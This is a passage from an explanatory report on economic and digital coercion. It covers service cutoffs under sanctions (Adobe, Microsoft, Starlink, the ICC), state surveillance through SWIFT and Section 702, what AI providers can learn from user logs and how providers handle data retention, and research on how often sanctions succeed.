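| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Musk, by most accounts | None known | Disputed | Appeal to Musk |
| US intelligence and imagery for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Commitment to peace talks | About a week | Make a concession, ask other allies |
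| Prosecutor's email, 2025 | US government ordered it, and Microsoft apparently carried it out | None formal, but Washington objected to his investigations | No reported restoration | Change provider |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | None | At most 12 days | Sue, change provider |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | None, but its terms forbade mass surveillance | No reported restoration | Move the data |

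### Adobe and Nayara: how much did the law require?

In August 2019 President Trump barred Americans from dealing with the Venezuelan government. The order also targeted the government's supporters, but the US Treasury said that Americans could still deal with ordinary Venezuelans. On 7 October Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, nevertheless announced that the order required it to deactivate every account in Venezuela, and gave users until 28 October to download their files. At first it also said that the order prevented it from paying refunds, but it soon reversed that position.

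Adobe's plan looks like overcompliance. The company had no easy way to tell a freelance designer from a ministry employee, and closing every account removed the risk of serving the wrong one. On 28 October it announced that the US government had licensed it to continue, a decision in which its customers had no part.

It is less clear whether Microsoft went further than sanctions required when it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services, including Outlook email and the meeting program Teams. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite "fully paid-up licences" (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

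Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions. EU sanctions apply to European companies, including Microsoft's subsidiaries there, and to business done inside the EU. Whether they required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services therefore depends on which part of Microsoft was supplying them and from where. Neither company has explained this publicly. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports that Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the rules.

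Nayara hired the Indian company Rediff to provide communications in the meantime, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also sued Microsoft for breach of contract in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored all services two days later, just before the hearing, and both companies confirmed the restoration, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition, Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

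The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft may also have changed its reading of the EU rules. Microsoft has a subsidiary and many customers in India, so it had good reason to take an Indian court seriously. Many users lack that advantage. The loss of email was a small part of Nayara's trouble. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes production cuts at Nayara's refinery to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

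### Who disconnected the prosecutor?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in the court's cases against Americans and their allies, and the Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. American companies could no longer provide services to him without permission.

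In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and that it had never suspended services to the ICC. This reply is consistent with what the staff said, because Microsoft denied only that it had cut off the court. A month later, Satariano and Smialek (2025) wrote in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended Khan's account and that the company said it had made the decision in consultation with the court.

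Microsoft then gave a different account. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, one of its British executives, told members of parliament that terminating the service was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's, and that the court could switch its own users on and off, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this testimony and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The claim that the court disabled the account itself therefore has little support. Microsoft most likely disabled the account, with the court's knowledge, because American law forbade the company to serve Khan.

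### Judges without bank cards

The United States had sanctioned 17 people under this programme by October 2026, including many of the court's judges. ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*, which relays a report in The Times, describes the effects on some of them. Judge Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that companies had blocked or cancelled her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight and without notice. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze could not send money home to Georgia to pay a relative's carer. Cybernews reports that another judge, Kimberly Prost, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada.

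Amazon and Apple had to obey the sanctions because they are American. Visa and Mastercard are American too, so a Dutch bank may also be unable to supply a working credit card. The American rules do not necessarily stop European banks from providing an ordinary euro account, but banks have closed accounts anyway, according to Realtid's *Stängda konton*. Like the Turkish bank with Iranian customers in the earlier example, they gain little from a judge's account and could lose far more in American business.

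It is unclear how much of this is overcompliance. Foreign companies risk sanctions themselves if they materially support a listed person, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, so the banks' fear has some basis. The Dutch government has talked to service providers to discourage them from doing more than the sanctions require, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The judges can petition the US Treasury to take them off the list, but the Treasury is part of the government that is trying to influence their work.

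Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading who studies the court's technology, told JusticeInfo that the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first few months of the sanctions but that investigations continued. The Associated Press headline of May 2025 therefore overstated the effect of the sanctions when it said they had "halted" the court's work.

### The court changes its software, and Washington sanctions the court

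On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. An American order can't disable the copies the court already has. But office software was probably among the easier things to replace. JusticeInfo reports that the prosecutor's office stores and analyses evidence in RelativityOne, a cloud service from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and uses a second American service as its central evidence store. Thorne said the court was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how much of the switch was complete.

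On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, but also issued licences that postponed or limited the effects. One lets the court's routine business, such as salaries, rent and member states' contributions, continue until 7 April 2027. The State Department said this was to give member states time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to a statement carried in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026). This is an explicit threat with a deadline, aimed at the governments that fund the court as well as at the court.

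Another licence, with no stated expiry, covers internet services, cloud storage and office software, the services Europeans had most feared losing. Cybernews quotes Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, who reads the exemption as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. If so, it is a modest concession, because the US government can revoke the licence and it doesn't cover people who are individually under sanctions. A sanctioned judge can still lose an email account, for example, even if the judge's clerk may lawfully keep one.

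### Decisions by the provider

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, though no government had ordered it to. In May Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an urgent review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit.

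By then the unit had apparently moved the data. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reprints part of the Guardian's reporting, says it did so within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. The unit had several weeks' warning and another large supplier to turn to, so Microsoft's decision probably did little to stop the surveillance.

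Ukraine's army had no comparable substitute for Starlink in September 2022, when Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in "a major act of war". He also said that American sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without government approval. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk had declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one, though the effect on the drones was the same.

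In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious incident, citing unnamed sources. They said that during the Ukrainian counteroffensive of autumn 2022, Musk ordered a shutdown of Starlink in an area that included part of the Kherson region, and at least a hundred terminals went offline. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, one businessman interrupted an allied army's communications during a battle without an order from any government. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, which gave Kyiv a more formal arrangement but made it more dependent on Washington. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of a Starlink cutoff while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk denied this.

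### A week without American intelligence

A few days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued in public at the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government portal for commercial satellite images. Maxar, an American company, had taken many of the images Ukraine relied on, but the US government had bought them and decided who could use the portal.

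American officials linked the pause to doubts about whether Zelensky was committed to peace talks. On 11 March, at a meeting in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too, and the United States lifted the pause at once. The US government had attached a demand to a cutoff and got what it asked for within about a week. But the concession committed Ukraine to little unless Russia agreed, which it didn't, and the simultaneous halt to weapons deliveries may have mattered more than the loss of images. France said it was still sharing intelligence, though it had far fewer satellites. Russian forces advanced quickly in the Kursk region during the pause, but they had been preparing the attack before it began, so it is hard to know how much the loss of intelligence helped them.

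### Could Washington ground an ally's F-35s?

The pause made several governments that had bought the F-35, an American fighter jet, wonder whether Washington could disable it remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said in March 2025 that there was "no kill switch", and Belgian and Swiss officials also rejected the idea. All of them had a stake in the answer, the Pentagon as a seller and the Belgians and Swiss as buyers defending an expensive choice. Nobody has produced public evidence of such a device.

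The aircraft depends on continuing American support. Its computers identify enemy radars by comparing signals with a library called a mission data file, which specialists prepare for most foreign users at an air base in Florida. Without new files the jet can still fly, but it gets worse at recognising threats as the enemy changes its equipment. A networked logistics system tracks maintenance and orders parts, and the Pentagon owns the shared spares until somebody fits them to an aircraft. A country that lost all this support could keep flying for a while by using its own stores and taking parts from some jets to repair others, but no public source establishes for how long.

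Shared supplies can also protect a user. When Britain suspended some arms exports to Israel in September 2024, it exempted most F-35 parts because it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the supply to every other operator. The United States has more control because it manages the shared stock. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, an ally, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, though it withheld new aircraft rather than disabling delivered ones. Turkey refused to give up the system and lost jets for which it had already paid about $1.4 billion.

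## What can the controller of a hub see, and what could an AI provider learn from its users?

A state that controls a hub can benefit by watching what passes through it, without cutting anyone off. This is called the panopticon effect, and the US government has used it to monitor bank messages and internet communications since at least 2001. AI providers receive a newer kind of record, which can include users' reasoning about decisions they have not yet made.

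### Bank messages after September 2001

Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury started the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It obtained payment messages from SWIFT's computer centre in Virginia with administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The subpoenas were secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury's legal basis was an order against terrorist financing that President Bush issued on 23 September 2001.

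SWIFT's centres stored copies of the same messages so that one could take over if another failed. Even a payment from Brussels to Madrid left a copy in Virginia. As the legal news service Out-Law pointed out, a subpoena served there reached transactions in more than 200 countries. A message typically names the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount. An analyst who starts with one suspect's account can find who sent money to it, and then who sent money to those senders.

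American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. The U.S. Treasury called this a "grave loss", because the programme's value came from terrorists not knowing it existed. A threat to cut off a service, by contrast, can only work if the target knows about it.

The exposure also reduced Washington's access somewhat. Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken data protection law, and SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be copied to Virginia. The Treasury then needed European cooperation to get those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a revised one, which took effect that August. Europol, the EU's police agency, now checks that each American request is narrow enough, and analysts may search the data only for people they already have reason to link to terrorism. The check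 was weak at first. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the requests were almost identical and too vague to assess.

The programme has produced thousands of leads for investigators in America and elsewhere, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* (2019). Press reports credit it with helping to find Hambali, an organiser of the 2002 Bali bombings. Outsiders can't check most such claims, and a lead doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* describes the programme as ongoing and limited to counterterrorism. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, suggested that the National Security Agency was also secretly reading SWIFT traffic outside the agreement. The European Commission investigated and said it had found no evidence of a breach.

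### Orders to American internet companies

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the US government surveil foreigners abroad without individual warrants. American communications companies have to help, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains. A court approves the general rules each year, and the agencies pick the targets. Under the PRISM programme, the government gives a company an identifier such as an email address, and the company hands over the messages sent to and from it. The government can also compel access to traffic on the internet's "backbone", according to Grayer's *FISA* (2026).

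Snowden's documents named Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple among the companies in PRISM. The companies denied giving the government direct access to their servers, but their denial is compatible with being legally required to answer individual government demands.

The agencies collect the communications of nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Section 702's definition of foreign intelligence extends beyond terrorism to information about foreign powers that bears on American foreign policy, so a finance minister's email can be a lawful target.

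Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on reforms, but the surveillance did not stop. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The court had already approved it, and that approval remains valid even though the statute has expired, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Supporters want to renew the law before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). The main reform under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans, so it would not protect a foreign ministry.

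AI companies probably fall under Section 702 too, because the law covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. No public document shows that the government has served a Section 702 order on an AI company.

### Does it help to store the data at home?

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. This limits the protection a foreign customer gets by asking an American provider to keep its data in a local data centre. Congress passed the Act after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Investigators still need the usual legal authority, which for the contents of messages is generally a warrant, and a provider can sometimes object that foreign law forbids the disclosure.

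In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux, under oath, said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

### What an AI provider receives

When somebody asks a hosted AI model a question, the provider receives the text (the prompt) and any attached files. It usually also reprocesses the earlier conversation, because the model itself retains nothing between requests. The provider also learns which account sent the request, when and from what internet address, and often who pays for it.

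Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, send much more. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent opens dozens of files, runs the program and sends the results back to the model, which chooses the next step. The provider may receive most of the program, though the engineer typed only one sentence. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects, which could include email and calendars.

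Business contracts usually limit what a provider may do with this material, but staff may use personal accounts that those contracts don't cover. Outside contractors rate some ChatGPT conversations and can see a summary of what the service remembers about the user, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relays reporting by 404 Media. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but admits it can miss some. The setting that permits this review is on by default for personal accounts and off for business ones. Anthropic may keep a consumer's chats, without names, for up to five years if the consumer lets the company train on them.

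### What providers find in their own logs

Until recently, the volume of text would have protected most users, because nobody could read it all. AI models can now do much of the reading. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that has a model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group. The company ran it on a million conversations. Clio also helped uncover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts sent similarly structured prompts.

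Anthropic's country figures, published in September 2025, show how much a provider can learn about a population from such counts. Israelis used its Claude models about seven times as much as would be expected from the size of their working-age population. In India, more than half of use was for programming, compared with about a third worldwide. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published the same month, used automated classifiers to sort more than a million messages. For about 130,000 users, the researchers also matched messages to data on employment and education, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

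Clio also hides small groups, so nobody can use the published results to study a ministry. But these limits are company policy, and a provider that can count programming questions in India could technically count them in one government department.

AI companies have already found evidence of foreign states' work in their logs. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A Russian military intelligence group had been asking about satellite communications and radar imaging, which revealed some of its interests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence for others to check. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a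 user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about a covert campaign against critics abroad, effectively showing the campaign's internal documents to an American company.

### A ministry, a contractor and a negotiating team

Suppose that Southland's finance ministry, a company that makes its missiles and the team negotiating with Westland all use an AI service from Westland. The table gives examples of what the provider could learn if it kept and read everything.

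| User | From a single query | From a pattern across staff | From a change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Unpublished currency reserves, in a draft speech | Twelve officials are asking about the same bank | Questions about limits on moving money abroad rise from two a week to fifty |
| Missile company | A fault in the guidance software | Which foreign parts appear in many engineers' files | Work moves from design to test results, so a launch may be near |
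| Negotiating team | The largest concession the cabinet would accept | Which arguments the team keeps rehearsing | The team stops drafting opening offers and starts on a compromise |

The provider could learn still more by combining the accounts. The ministry asks how to find $80 million by March. The missile company drafts a training plan for a foreign radar. The negotiators ask how Westland's sanctions law treats purchases from its rival. None of them says that Southland plans a purchase, but the provider could infer that it is about to buy the rival's radar.

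Payment records would show this purchase only after money had moved. Traffic data, which records who contacts whom and when, might show that the ministry and the company were suddenly in touch every day. Westland could learn of the plan from the AI logs while it still had time to block the purchase, and could also see which options Southland had rejected and why.

This information would also make threats more profitable. In the earlier bargaining example, Southland would concede up to $600 million to avoid a cutoff. Suppose Westland doesn't know this and thinks the limit is equally likely to be $400 million or $600 million. If it demands $600 million, it expects a refusal half the time and an average gain of $300 million, before counting the cost of carrying out the threat. It does better to demand $400 million, which Southland would accept in either case. If Westland then reads a memo giving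 the true limit, it can demand $600 million, and Southland concedes $200 million more even though the service is never cut off.

The logs could also mislead Westland. An official who asks about a banking collapse may be running a training exercise, and Southland could plant false memos if it suspected Westland was reading the logs. Faking a pattern of payments is harder because somebody has to move real money.

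### Has any government used AI logs this way?

Police have obtained AI conversations. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from ChatGPT prompts, in a child abuse investigation. A court has also made OpenAI preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. A judge in the New York Times' copyright case against the company ordered this in May 2025, and OpenAI had to comply until that September.

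There is no public evidence that a government has read another government's AI conversations to gain an advantage in bargaining. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the SWIFT programme stayed secret for almost five years and PRISM for about six, and companies that receive intelligence orders are usually forbidden to reveal them.

### Why Anthropic began keeping business logs

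Providers also have their own reasons to keep conversations. Some business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes each prompt and answer after processing the request. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its Mythos 5 model and for Fable 5, which was subject to that month's US order on foreign users. It kept prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud.

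Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic says that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated warning, and they can't alter the record of their access. Anthropic may keep data beyond 30 days if the automated system has flagged it or the law requires it.

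OpenAI agreed about the problem. One of its managers gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks what security tools can detect, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But in August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention, using automated checks on data that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company says it would receive only the category and severity of each alert. (The law still requires it to report apparent child abuse material, so it keeps flagged images.)

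Anthropic had predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular, and it changed course in September after customers objected. The November 2026 version of its *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

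The longer-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. The cloud company occasionally runs Anthropic's software to scan the data for 15 minutes, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert without the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped to design the system.

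These designs greatly reduce what a curious employee could read. They protect a foreign government less, because customers usually store their data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also American. The scanning software also has to read the conversations, and whoever controls its updates could change what it looks for. Even bare alerts can be informative, since repeated warnings about cyberattack tools would reveal a good deal about Southland's missile company.

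### Can technology keep the provider out?

A zero-retention contract works well against later demands for data, because a provider can't hand over what it has deleted. OpenAI said the 2025 preservation order did not affect business customers with zero retention. But the contract doesn't stop a government from ordering the provider to copy future requests as they arrive.

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider and in storage, but the provider normally has to decrypt it to run the model. Methods that compute directly on encrypted text exist but are still far too slow for large models. Encrypted traffic can also reveal what a prompt is about. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which could often detect whether somebody was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from the size and timing of the encrypted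 data alone. Several providers have since added random padding to make the attack harder.

Confidential computing is designed to protect the prompt while the model is running. The processor keeps the program's memory encrypted, so the owner of the machine can't simply read it. Before sending the prompt, the customer's computer requests a signed statement from the processor of which software is running. This is called remote attestation. If the software matches a version the customer trusts, the customer's computer encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can decrypt it, then sends it.

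Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests that it processes in the cloud, and OpenAI has begun a closed test of its own version, Private Inference, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this infrastructure, lists software updates and incident handling among the remaining challenges. An update changes the software that the customer has checked, so somebody has to inspect the new version or trust the provider's description of it.

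The customer also has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys could fake the signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers don't have but a government could get by sending officials into a data centre on its own territory. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make most of the chips used for this purpose, are also American companies.

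If Southland's ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no foreign provider receives its prompts. The ministry may have to accept a weaker model, and its own staff have to keep hackers out. An agent that searches the web will still send its search terms to whoever runs the search engine.

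## How often do cutoffs work, and can the target retaliate?

ZTE gave in to a cutoff within weeks, Huawei largely recovered without a deal to lift the restrictions, and Russia has kept fighting through more than four years of sanctions. Political scientists have studied hundreds of disputes like these, and their estimates of how often economic coercion works range from about 4 to 56 percent, mainly because they count different cases and define success differently.

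### From 34 percent to 4

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 cases between the First World War and 2000. Some cases had several targets or goals, which made 204 observations, and they judged 70 of these (34 percent) successful. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions achieved its goal, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an observation needed at least a 3 on both. If a government got everything it wanted (4) but the sanctions played only a minor part (2), the observation counted as a failure.

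Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, but in only 21 percent of cases when the aim was to stop a minor military adventure. They also worked more often between countries on cordial terms (46 percent) than between antagonists (19 percent), as Drezner's argument about expected conflict predicts.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes reported among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study. He accepted only five, or about 4 percent of all cases. He concluded that force or a foreign-backed coup had decided 18 of the others and that the target had made no real concession in eight. Another six were trade disputes, and the evidence was inconclusive in the remaining three.

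Pape counted sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after somebody had threatened or imposed sanctions, and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. When a target faced both sanctions and military force, this rule usually leads him to attribute the concession to force. Rhodesia's white minority government, for example, gave up power 14 years after sanctions began, but Pape attributes this to the guerrilla war. He also argues that Britain's prime minister withdrew from Suez mainly because he feared a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, whereas Clayton and colleagues cite the crisis as a successful financial threat.

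Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. Hufbauer and colleagues had counted the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 as a success for sanctions, but the League had rejected sanctions in favour of a show of naval force. However, Pape re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. He also asked whether sanctions work on their own, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues give them credit for contributing to a larger campaign. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original team, debated him in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The team's 2007 edition still put the success rate at 34 percent.

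### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, not ones they only threatened. Suppose Westland threatens 100 countries with a cutoff. Sixty comply at once because refusing would hurt them too much. Westland cuts off the other 40, and ten of those later give in. A researcher who studies only the cutoffs finds a success rate of 25 percent, though Westland got its way with 70 of the 100 countries. This selection problem arises because the targets most likely to yield do so before the sanctions begin, which leaves the most stubborn ones in the data.

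Drezner found that only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer team's earlier data ended at the threat stage, and the team coded four of those five as complete successes. He also compared two lists of Russian pressure on other countries in the 1990s. The list of imposed sanctions had five cases and a 40 percent success rate. His own list, which included threats, had 39 cases and a 59 percent success rate.

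A much larger dataset, TIES (Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions), covers both threats and imposed sanctions. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, describe 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Threats and sanctions succeeded in 27 percent of cases if success means that the target gave in at least partly, and in 41 percent if negotiated settlements also count. The second figure rises to 56 percent if we exclude the 388 cases that were still open or had an unknown outcome.

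If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 567 cases that ended with a threat succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the 845 in which a government imposed sanctions (37 percent). The direction of the difference fits the selection argument, but the difference is much smaller than in the Westland example. More than half of the successes came after sanctions began, so governments evidently often misjudge each other at the threat stage.

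The dataset's cases come from news archives, so it would have missed a government that gave in quietly. Almost half the cases are purely trade disputes, which Pape would leave out because the governments involved care only about money. Drezner replies that telling a country to rewrite its labour or environmental laws is a political demand too.

### Coercing, weakening and signalling

Sanctions can have aims other than a change of policy. The Allies blockaded Germany in the First World War both to weaken its army and to make civilians demand peace. Pape judges that the blockade achieved the first aim but not the second. He calls pressure aimed at weakening the military economic warfare, and measures it by the fall in military production.

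A government may also impose sanctions to show disapproval, without expecting the target to change. Hufbauer and colleagues cite President George H. W. Bush's measures against China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. On their scale, such a case is a failure even if the sanctions sent exactly the message Bush intended. At the other extreme, the political scientist David Baldwin argued that sanctions partly succeed if they harm the target at all. Pape objected that, by that standard, sanctions could never fail.

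Newer research rates the effectiveness of sanctions separately for each aim. A Graduate Institute database covers every targeted sanction the United Nations imposed between 1991 and 2014, divided into 63 episodes. Biersteker and Bergeijk report that these sanctions were effective 10 percent of the time when they aimed to change behaviour, and 27 percent when they aimed to constrain the target or send a signal.

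| Study | Cases | Meaning of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gives in partly or fully | 27% |
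| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The 1,024 of these with a known outcome | Same, or a negotiated settlement | 56% |
| Biersteker and Bergeijk | UN targeted sanctions | Change in behaviour | 10% |
| Biersteker and Bergeijk | UN targeted sanctions | Constraint or signal | 27% |

The same cutoff can count as a success or a failure depending on the aim it is judged by. American controls have kept Huawei's chips years behind the best, so they look fairly successful as an attempt to weaken the company, but they achieved little as coercion.

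None of these percentages is a good forecast of whether a cutoff of payments or cloud services will work. The datasets mix such cutoffs with tariffs, travel bans and cuts in foreign aid, and they end too early to include most of the cases in the previous sections. Their more useful finding is that cooperation between the countries applying pressure helps. By the strict definition, 51 percent of multilateral efforts in TIES succeeded, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones.

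### China's rare-earth controls

Most of the targets in these datasets could do little to hurt the country that sanctioned them, but China can do a great deal, partly because of its large share of the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some go into the powerful magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and fighter jets. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and produced 91 percent of the refined output.

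In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals, and magnets made from them, to any country. Shipments fell sharply while officials processed the applications, even though the rule banned nothing outright. The Business Times' *The rare-earth game*, an opinion piece, notes that European and American carmakers felt the effect at once because they kept very little in stock. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. Licence applications can also show Chinese officials which foreign companies use the metals and for what, which is a panopticon effect.

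On 9 October 2025 Beijing added more metals and technologies to its export controls and extended the controls beyond its borders. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of it, or if it was made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The threshold referred to the product's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A German company selling a $50 chip to a Korean customer would therefore need Beijing's permission if the chip contained more than five cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. The technology provision closely resembles the American rule that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei.

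Ten days before China's announcement, the United States had published a rule extending its export blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of the Chinese companies already on it. Trump responded to the Chinese controls by threatening a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, along with a December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In return, the United States postponed the subsidiaries rule and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*.

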